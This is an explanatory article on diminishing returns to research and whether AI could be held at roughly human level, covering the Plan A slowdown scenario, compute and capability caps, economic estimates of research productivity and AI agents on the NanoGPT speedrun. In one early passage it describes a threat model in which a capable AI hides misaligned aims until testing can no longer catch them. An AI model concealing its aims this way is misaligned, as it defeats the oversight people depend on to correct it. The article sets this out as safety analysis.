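# Diminishing returns to AI research and whether a cap on AI capability could hold

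## Research effort, AI progress and what it would mean to hold a cap

Research has diminishing returns when progress in a field takes more effort the further the field has advanced. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to help with AI research, and people disagree about whether progress will speed up as a result or slow down as the problems get harder. Some who expect a slowdown also conclude that governments and companies could hold AI at roughly human level for years while researchers learn how to make stronger systems safe.

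### The proposal to stop at human level

Under this proposal, developers would take AI to about the level of a skilled person and stop. They would then use the pause and the systems themselves to study alignment (how to make an AI system pursue the aims people intend for it) before anyone builds anything stronger. *An attempt to steelman OpenAI's alignment plan* discusses an early version of this idea, OpenAI's goal of building a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher and running it at large scale. *Could we automate AI alignment research?* recounts that Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, hoped for systems that would do thousands of years' worth of research every week.

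The most detailed version is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify. The agreement, Plan A, delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, explained the plan in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Development pauses in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", and the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

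In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) would rather stop before AI reaches human level, but he gives the two usual reasons for stopping there: AI is not catastrophically dangerous until it passes human level, and human-level AI will help with safety research.

The first reason rests on the worry that a mistake with a much stronger system might be impossible to correct. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. Kokotajlo describes how that could happen. A capable system with the wrong aims might understand its situation and hide those aims until it no longer had to. Engineers improve most technologies by testing them and repairing the faults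 they find, but developers could not find this fault by testing.

The second reason is the amount of work. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the plan's authors, alignment might take hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion human-level systems, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years. These figures are guesses, and Kokotajlo's also assumes that the human-level systems are aligned, which is part of what the research has to establish.

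Dickens acknowledges that "human level" has no agreed meaning. He applies the term to AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adopts a stricter definition of general AI, which requires performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Plan A uses top experts as its standard. AI could meet these standards years apart, and no system yet meets any of them on every task. By early 2025 the best models already outscored doctoral-level scientists on difficult science questions, but Dickens observes that recent models have improved more in mathematics and coding than in writing or philosophy. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* recorded in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, so a limit based on mathematics would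 restrict a different model first than a limit based on programming.

For anyone who wants to stop at human level, skill at AI research matters more than any other skill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's plan for a human-level alignment researcher, arguing that such a system would also be a human-level capabilities researcher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between "narrow" capabilities, at optimising AI on research benchmarks, and "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A system could be worse than people at most jobs and still be better than them at AI research. The number of AI workers matters too. Under Plan A it doubles once or twice a year during the pause, so the total work they can do keeps growing even if no single system becomes any cleverer.

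### Caps, stalls and stability

A cap is a deliberate limit, so whoever sets it has to choose what to limit. They could forbid any system that scores above a set level on agreed capability tests. Plan A's pause at expert level is a cap of this kind. This kind of cap directly limits the capabilities people fear, but it depends on the tests being accurate, and a developer may not know how high a model will score until after training it.

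They could instead cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so developers have already exceeded the proposed limit. A compute cap is easier to verify than a capability cap because inspectors can locate chips and check how their owners use them. But compute is only a proxy for capability, so the draft also legally prohibits research that would make AI more capable without larger training runs.

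A government can combine these limits or rely mainly on one. Plan A lets compute grow and holds back algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* leans towards starting instead with a ban on building more computing hardware and slow progress in software.

A stall differs from all of these because nobody chose it. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) include capability plateaus among the futures they map in *Advanced AI*. A stall and a successful cap would look the same on a chart of the best available system, but under a cap developers may well know how to go further and have agreed or been forced to hold back, whereas in a stall they do not know how. A stall needs no inspectors, but it ends whenever someone finds the missing idea, and nobody can plan a research programme around that date. Kokotajlo points out that people have repeatedly predicted that deep learning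 would hit a wall, and that developers got past each predicted barrier within a couple of years. Diminishing returns are mainly a reason to expect an unplanned slowdown. Whether they also help to enforce a deliberate limit needs a separate argument.

That argument depends on whether the cap is stable. A cap is stable if small breaches or slow drift stay small, and unstable if each breach makes further breaches easier. Suppose a breach lifts capability above the limit by x, and its consequences raise it by a further kx, then k²x, and so on. The total excess settles at 2x if k is one half, but grows without limit if k is 1 or more.

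Two things push k up. A stronger system can speed up the research that leads to the next one, and a government that fears a rival is running a secret project has a reason to start its own. Forethought argues that Plan A makes both problems worse over time. The plan's compute stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled acceleration about five times faster. The acceleration would be about 25 times as fast as without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

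Even a stable cap can end, because governments can repeal it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimated chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Developers get more capable AI by using more computing power in training or by using it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used to train notable frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Developers have also used computing power better through new designs, such as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), training that lets a model reason before it answers, and cleaner or purpose-made data. Researchers usually call these improvements algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers the name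 a bit of a misnomer, since most of the gain might come from data.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little training compute a given capability takes. If the compute needed halves, A doubles. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by A. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute to reach some capability when A is 1. Two years later, better methods and data have reduced the compute needed to 50 units, so A is 2. If the developer has also bought more hardware and trains its next model with 400 units, its effective compute is 400 × 2 = 800. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on 800 units.

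The growth rate of A is much less certain than that of compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses threefold a year, which together with the growth in compute makes effective compute rise more than tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. These estimates differ partly because they count different things. The GPT-2 figure tracks one old and modest target, while Epoch AI tries to include the later stages of training, on which companies publish little. All three put the annual gain at twofold or more, which compounds quickly.

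A single number for A also leaves out the effect of scale. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When a method's advantage grows with scale, a developer who only buys more hardware will seem to have made an algorithmic advance. Investment in compute may also lead to real algorithmic progress, for example because researchers with more hardware can try out more complex ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecasts on a model that includes this spillover.

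### The idea production function

To relate A to the work behind it, economists use a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995, the idea production function. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, as does Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast A rises. R is research effort, the total work that people or AI systems put into research at a given time. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

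λ (lambda) governs what extra effort buys at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort brings only about 1.4 times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this loss stepping on toes.

β (beta) governs fishing-out, the effect by which further gains get harder once researchers have taken the easier ones. Its meaning is plainer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a percentage growth rate:

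(dA/dt) / A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces, and if β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. If β is negative, past discoveries make the next percentage gain easier.

Now let effort grow at a steady rate, g_R, as a field hires more people each year. Rising effort pushes the growth rate of A up in proportion to λ · g_R, and fishing-out drags it down in proportion to β · g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of A itself. Growth holds steady when the push and the drag are equal:

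λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns parameter. As long as β is positive, the growth of A tends towards this rate. If A is growing faster, the drag exceeds the push and growth slows, and if A is growing more slowly, the opposite happens.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 1.2, then r is 0.5, and A grows at 10% a year when effort grows at 20%. After about three and a half years, effort has doubled and A is still growing at 10%, so each unit of effort yields half as much percentage growth. Research productivity can therefore fall, as economists report it has for the economy as a whole, while progress stays steady, as long as effort keeps rising. If effort levels off, A continues to rise but by a shrinking percentage. If β were 1 instead, A would then gain the same absolute amount every year.

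When effort grows steadily, cumulative research (all the research done to date) grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies A by 2 at r = 1, by 4 at r = 2, and by about 1.4 at r = 0.5.

In this account people supply the effort, and its growth comes from outside the formula. Once AI systems supply it, R depends on A, and progress can speed up further progress. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns could prevent it. The case for a human-level plateau depends on two questions about diminishing returns. The first is whether, with physical compute and human labour fixed, they prevent a runaway rise in the growth rate of A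 when AI research proceeds freely. The second is whether they keep a cap in place, so that capability stays below a chosen line, perhaps for decades, while some research continues, openly or in secret, and some of the people doing it have reasons to cross the line.

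## Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its results in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. In nearly every case, effort rose steeply while the growth rate of the results held steady or fell. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working paper of the same title explains the method and gives annual rates for each field, which differ slightly from the published ones.

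### Counting researchers and results

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of A / effective number of researchers

A is the quantity a field is trying to improve, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre. Many growth models assume that the ratio of A's growth rate to the number of researchers is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing by the same percentage every year forever. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

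The number of researchers is hard to observe, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually estimates research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. Suppose a field spends $100 million when such a worker earns $50,000, and $300 million when the same worker earns $100,000. Spending has tripled, but the number of researchers it could hire has risen only from 2,000 to 3,000, so effort has grown by half. This method also roughly adjusts for talent. If a field expands by hiring less able people at lower salaries, its spending and measured effort both rise by less.

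Bloom and colleagues also set λ to 1, so any loss from duplicated work appears in these figures as a fall in research productivity. When they repeated the calculation with λ at 0.75 as a check, the declines were typically about three quarters as large, and research productivity still fell in nearly every case.

### Moore's law, step by step

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues use this constant rate for the whole period from 1971 to 2014. They measure research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers, adjusting for conglomerates that also do other research, and dividing the total by wages. By this measure, effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level.

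If research effort in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity was 35% in that year and 35% / 18, or about 1.9%, in 2014. The amount of research that raised chip density by 35% in 1971 therefore raised it by less than 2% in 2014. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year over those 43 years, halving about every ten years.

β compares that decline with the progress that went with it:

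β = 6.8% / 35% ≈ 0.2, and therefore r = λ/β = 1/0.2 = 5

Transistor density on chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times, so about five doublings of density accompanied each doubling of effort.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when r is high. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by only about 13%, but density doubled every two years, so the losses added up. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that firms kept expanding their research despite falling returns.

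The value of λ hardly affects this result. With λ at 0.75, research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, β is about 0.15, and r is 0.75/0.15, which is again about 5. Under steady growth, r is the ratio of the two growth rates, so λ cancels out.

The choice of research to count matters more. If Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, effort rises only 8-fold and r is about 7. On their broadest count, effort rises 26-fold and r is about 4.6. The choice of output matters too. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) also measure the productivity of the semiconductor industry, using alternative wage series, and get a β of 0.3, or an r a little above 3. Any value of r depends on the units of A. If the benefit of a chip grew only with the square root of its transistor count, r for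 that benefit would be half as large.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the US economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by average yield per acre on US farms, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. In a slide presentation on the paper, Bui (2025) explains that the economists preferred this measure to yield per farmer because yield per farmer depends heavily on machinery. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed grew 23-fold, while research productivity fell by 9.9% a year. If research on protecting crops is included, research effort for corn grew about fivefold and research productivity fell by 6.2% a year. Cotton is an exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3% a year on this wider count.

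Medical progress is harder to express as a percentage. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count the new compounds the US regulator approves each year. That number shows little trend, while research effort grew about 6% a year from 1970 to 2015, and research productivity fell by 3.5% a year. For cancer and heart disease, they estimate the years of life saved by lower death rates, and measure effort by the number of publications or clinical trials. Productivity in cancer research fell by 0.6% a year if all publications count as effort and by 5.7% if only trials do. Productivity in the field also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it began to fall, so research can become easier for a time before it becomes harder.

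These fields might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also study publicly traded US companies. They treat growth in a firm's sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker as the product of its research. Among firms they could follow over three decades, research productivity fell by 4.5% to 14.5% a year, depending on the measure. They leave out decades in which a firm shrank, because research did not cause the shrinkage, but assigning those decades a nominal growth rate of 1% only changes the fall on the sales measure from 11.1% to 10.3% a year. On the same measure, research productivity rose at about one in eight firms. The published version adds data from the US Census of Manufactures. According to Bui, these data show a fall of 7.8% a year, or 6.0% when the economists count scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages.

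For the whole economy, A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has gradually declined. Research productivity has fallen by 5.3% a year, halving about every 13 years, so the United States must double its research effort that often to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

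Bloom and colleagues needed both the case studies and the national figures because either alone could mislead. National research productivity could fall even if it were constant for every product, because a growing economy divides its researchers among more and more products. The case studies count against this possibility. Productivity could also fall for every product but not for the economy, if inventors kept opening new fields as research in the old ones became less productive, but the national figures count against that.

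The table gives Bloom and colleagues' results from the 2017 working paper, with r calculated as 1/β. Where a crop has two figures, the first counts seed research alone and the second includes crop protection. Medicine has no β because its results are not in percentages.

| Field | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
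| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9%, −6.2% | 7.2, 4.5 | 0.14, 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3%, −4.4% | 6.3, 3.8 | 0.16, 0.26 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4%, +1.3% | 2.5, −0.9 | 0.4, undefined |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1%, −3.3% | 6.8, 3.7 | 0.15, 0.27 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | none | none |
| Cancer (publications, trials) | 1975–2006 | −0.6%, −5.7% | none | none |
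| Heart disease (publications, trials) | 1968–2011 | −3.7%, −7.2% | none | none |
| Firms (range over four measures) | three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |

Research productivity fell at similar rates in chips (6.8% a year) and in the whole economy (5.3% a year). But the economy's TFP grew by only about 1.5% a year, compared with 35% for chips, so the economy has a β above 3 and an r of about 0.3. The published version of the paper implies an r of 0.32, and a replication by Epoch AI gives 0.25.

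The highest r is therefore about 17 times the value for the whole economy. Ten times as much cumulative research doubles A at an r of 0.3 and multiplies it by 100,000 at an r of 5. Diminishing returns exist in both cases but lead to very different outcomes, so anyone who argues that AI progress will slow because ideas are getting harder to find has to say which of these fields AI research resembles.

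### Disputes over the yardstick

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Should-Read* (2017), agreed that progress is getting harder when the amount of research is compared with percentage growth, as Bloom and colleagues do, but asked why that should be the standard. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculated how much the result for computer chips depends on this choice. Chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors rather than a fixed percentage, the productivity of chip research rose about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

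Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They call their definition of an idea convenient and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Absolute and percentage gains are also two ways of describing the same facts. In the idea production function, the absolute gain from each unit of effort varies with A^(1−β) when λ is 1. If β is below 1, as for chips, absolute gains become easier as A rises, even while percentage gains become harder. If β is above 1, both become harder. Most of the crop estimates and the figure for the US economy are well above 1, so measuring absolute instead of percentage gains reverses the finding for chips but not for those cases. The choice of scale also does not alter r, which depends on how fast effort and A grew.

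Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently. Bloom and colleagues measure life expectancy in years because it has risen in a straight line, but measure yields in percentages even though they have also risen in a roughly straight line. If economists choose whichever scale makes past progress look steady, any rise in effort will appear as a fall in research productivity. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between fields and of the broad claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. It doesn't undermine the narrower finding that keeping up the historical pace of progress has taken more and more researchers, which Guzey and colleagues accept would be reasonable to study.

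### Disputes over the data

The national figures depend on total factor productivity (TFP), which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though few people would say Italian technology got worse. Recessions and badly allocated investment also affect TFP, and it barely captures free services such as Wikipedia.

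The published paper's reply, as Bui summarises it, is that research effort in most of the cases grows by 5% to 7% a year or faster, so it doubles every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity had stayed constant, the true growth rate of A would have doubled just as often. No one has observed such an acceleration, and an error that understates growth by the same amount every year could not hide it.

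This reply is a better defense of the downward trend than of the size of r. If true innovation had always been twice as fast as TFP growth, research productivity would still have fallen by 5.3% a year, but β would be 1.7 instead of 3.4, and r would be about 0.6 instead of 0.3. The low r for the whole economy is therefore the least reliable number in the table, because it depends on the level of a growth rate that economists measure badly.

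For chips, Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions could erase the 18-fold rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues themselves reduce it to 8-fold by leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors. If half of the remaining semiconductor research in 2014 went into products such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold. If the average researcher also became a quarter as productive because the most talented people moved into software, the rise disappears. If older and more bureaucratic firms also make research twice as hard, it becomes a fall.

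Guzey and colleagues present this as a test of robustness and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant. The later steps are largely guesses. For the effect of talent, they draw on studies of mathematically gifted young people, in which the most able group was at least six times as likely as a slightly less able one to earn a patent or a science doctorate, but they only suppose that chip research has lost as much talent as their correction requires. Still, each of these corrections would raise r. With a 4-fold rise in effort, chip density doubled about ten times for each doubling of research. Critics of the chip study are therefore arguing that returns to research diminish even more slowly than Bloom and colleagues found, which doesn't support the view that progress will stall.

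### Whether the researchers or the ideas have changed

A growing profession may have to recruit less able people, which would lower research productivity per person even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. Weighting researchers by their wages corrects for part of this, but Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Average graduate earnings would then rise more slowly than the pay of a worker of constant ability, and dividing research spending by those earnings would overstate the growth of research effort.

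In their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues tested whether declining researcher ability could explain the fall in research productivity by adding one percentage point to annual wage growth. With this adjustment, research productivity still fell by 4.1% a year in the US economy (β = 2.5) and by 5.8% a year in chips (β unchanged at 0.2). Deflating research spending by GDP per person instead of wages gave similar results. Declining ability could explain the whole fall in chip research productivity only if the average researcher's ability had dropped to about one eighteenth of its 1971 level.

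A developer can copy a trained model exactly, so the ten-thousandth copy working on a problem is as able as the first. Any part of the historical decline that came from hiring weaker researchers would therefore not recur with AI researchers, and estimates of r based on human research would be somewhat too low for AI. With the one-point adjustment, r for the US economy rises from 0.29 to 0.4.

Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue instead that firms still produce ideas but turn them into less growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk likewise suggests that ideas may be harder to sell, not harder to find. If so, the company and national figures overstate how much harder ideas have become to find, because they measure the results of research by sales, employment or output. A firm's research could be as productive as ever while competitors or weak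 demand hold back its growth.

This explanation does not apply to the chip and crop studies, which count transistors and bushels. It also applies only weakly to algorithmic efficiency, which does not depend on whether anyone buys the product. The physical case studies are in this respect the better guide to AI research, but their results vary widely. Corn seed research has an r of 0.14 and chip research has an r of 5, a larger gap than between any other two fields in the table.

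### From chips and crops to AI

The history of other fields gives good reason to expect that AI research will also need growing effort to sustain a steady percentage rate of progress, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much that effort must grow. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring r, warns that poor data and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. Bloom and colleagues mostly compare one long-run average with another, which is a rough method even with decades of data. Estimates for software rely on shorter records.

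Like chip research, AI research has very quickly improved a quantity that engineers can measure. But fast progress does not show that r is high, since it could come from a fast increase in effort. AI research also resembles a whole economy in that gains in algorithmic efficiency come from entirely new methods as well as refinements of old ones, so β for AI depends on how often researchers find a new method when an old one is nearly exhausted. Bui notes that Bloom and colleagues studied established technologies and that productivity may still be rising in younger fields, as it did in cancer research until the mid-1980s.

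Progress did not stop in any of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. This is partly because of how they chose the fields, since measuring a trend over forty years requires a field that kept advancing for that long. They mention airplane speed as something that may have a large β and slow improvement, but do not measure it. Research effort also kept growing in the fields they studied, so the data contain no direct test of what happens when effort levels off.

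The idea production function can be used to estimate indirectly what would happen if research effort stopped growing. When λ is 1, A depends only on the cumulative total of research. If chip research had always grown at 6.8% a year, its total to date would equal about 15 years of work at the current level. If the industry then froze its effort, the total would take about 15 years to double. Chip density would double about five times in that period, or once every three years instead of every two. For the US economy, with effort growing at 4.3% a year and r at 0.3, the same freeze would leave TFP about 23% higher after 23 years, compared with about 34% higher if effort had kept growing. In both cases, freezing effort slows progress but does not produce a plateau within a few decades.

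## Why easy gains run out, and how far this applies to AI algorithms

The estimates of β measure how fast research productivity fell in each field, but they don't explain why it fell. The reason matters for AI, because something that slows a human profession may not slow thousands of copies of one program. Economists have suggested that researchers use up the easiest ideas, that some processes approach a natural limit, and that newcomers have more and more to learn. But every new idea can also be combined with older ones, which gives researchers more to try.

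### Used-up ideas and natural ceilings

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that researchers can find each idea only once, and gives two examples from AI. Developers made training more efficient by removing the many duplicates in text collected from the web. They also corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so a model can be too large as well as too small. Both improvements permanently raised algorithmic efficiency, A, but repeating them brings no further gain, so they no longer contribute to A's growth.

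Returns would diminish even if researchers tried ideas in random order. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats each idea as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K, or one in a thousand after a thousand draws. The size of the improvements depends on how common excellent ideas are. If they are fairly common, each doubling of the number of draws multiplies the best result by the same factor, which corresponds to a constant r. If they are very rare, each doubling only adds a fixed amount, and percentage growth falls towards zero. AI systems doing research may be able to try far more ideas than people can, but their chance of finding a better one falls in the same way.

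Ceilings also limit what AI researchers can achieve. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel that is 50% efficient can become at most twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Google's AI coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important kernel 23% faster. If that kernel had started at 50%, three improvements of this size would bring it to 93%, and a fourth would be impossible. But a low ceiling on one component does not put a low ceiling on A, as the 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 shows.

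### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, proposed that innovation gets harder partly because each generation of inventors has more earlier discoveries to learn. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Benjamin Jones, 2008; journal version 2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, people can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for inventing, or specialise, which means they need colleagues to complete a project.

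US patent records fit this account. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and it rose in all 36 technology categories that Jones examined. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, although Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those inventors were not a random sample.

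In Jones's model, this burden slows growth much as fishing-out does. It may therefore explain part of the β that economists measure, or it may be an extra obstacle beyond β.

This cause applies much less to AI, because it depends on how hard it is to pass knowledge from one person to another. A developer trains a model once, and every copy then starts with the same knowledge. A single model can also cover many specialties that people would have to divide among a team. If the burden of knowledge accounts for part of the β measured in crops or in the whole economy, β should be lower when AI does the research than it was when people did.

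The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One contributor told METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that his first record took about 70 hours, most of which he spent learning the code and the submission process. His latest took about ten minutes, though he does not consider that typical. A model trained on the code can skip most of those 70 hours, but its training doesn't cover later discoveries, so it still has to read about them or its developer has to train a successor.

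### New ideas as ingredients

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones. Each discovery then adds to the stock of ideas to combine, so research could create new opportunities faster than it uses them up. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn a huge number of possible ideas into usable ones.

Charles Jones works out how much combining ideas helps. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, or about a million with 20 ingredients and a billion with 30. Most of them are useless. The economist George Akerlof reportedly compared them to chicken ice cream. If excellent recipes are very rare, the best one improves only in proportion to N, so going from 20 ingredients to 30 multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand but makes the best one only about 50% better. Combination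 keeps ideas from running out, but in Jones's model steady percentage growth still requires a growing number of researchers to evaluate recipes.

AI research offers clear examples of useful combinations. In November 2024, a contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun cut a language model's training time by 8% by applying a design that computer vision researchers had published in 2015. Cunningham and Shetty note that later records built on this change.

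AI could also ease the limit that Weitzman identified, because agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can test ideas cheaply. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. The improvements included adjustments to settings and a change of random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. This is good evidence that agents can process many minor variations, but weaker evidence that they can process ideas that take weeks to test or that Cunningham and colleagues expect to be costly to verify, such as new model architectures.

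### The apple-picking model

Karpathy's agent found improvements that an expert had missed, yet agents have not replaced expert researchers. Cunningham and Shetty explain this by comparing research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, while agents work cheaply but can reach only the lower branches:

apples remaining = s · e^(−x−y) + (1 − s) · e^(−x)

Here s is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x is people's search effort, and y is the agents' search effort. Each effort equals the money spent multiplied by how quickly the searchers find apples with that money. The first term represents the apples left on the lower branches, where both people and agents can pick, and the second represents those left on the upper branches, which only people can reach.

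Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples, and find those at a tenth of the cost to people. If $1,000 buys an x of 0.1 or a y of 1, the following shares of apples remain.

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| $2,000 | 65% | 82% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 61% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 37% |

Agents make much faster progress than people at first, but by $5,000 they have found nearly all the gains they can. Spending another $5,000 on agents achieves almost nothing, while spending the same amount on people still brings large gains.

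The best strategy is to use agents first and switch to people when an extra dollar spent on either would bring the same progress. In this example, the switch comes after spending about $1,800, with two thirds of the apples remaining. Getting that far with people alone would have cost about $4,100. After the switch, each $1,000 of human work removes about 10% of the remaining apples, just as it would have without the agents. The agents save money and bring progress forward, but they don't make later human research any faster.

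A new model with a longer reach brings another jump and then another stall. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, because developers release models often, human discoveries create new openings for agents, and people use AI to speed up their own work. From a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, they estimate that agents' reach is between a week and a month of professional work on a well-studied problem.

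Agents could also extend their own reach, because some of the apples are improvements to AI itself. Suppose a new generation of agents can reach 45% of the apples instead of 40%. If the newly reachable apples raise the next generation's reach by more than five percentage points, the gains grow and progress sustains itself, but if they raise it by less, the gains shrink. The outcome depends on how many useful improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured.

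The model fixes the number of apples, so no discovery creates new ones. Tadepalli notes that it also treats AI labour as abundant, although every agent needs computing power to run. The model predicts a stall only because agents can't reach the upper branches. If they could do everything that human researchers can, s would be 1 and the second term would vanish. Agents would then keep making progress as people do, at a tenth of the cost in the example. Limited reach is therefore a reason to expect AI research to stall only while AI is worse than people at it.

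### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026 METR published a direct comparison of human and AI spending on the same research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a small version of GPT-2 to a set accuracy at predicting text as fast as possible, always on the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 successive records. In an April note on the contest, METR (2026) counted four recent records by AI agents.

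METR measures agents by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. Agents make more progress than people for the same money only below that budget. In the apple-picking example, the horizon is a little over $5,000.

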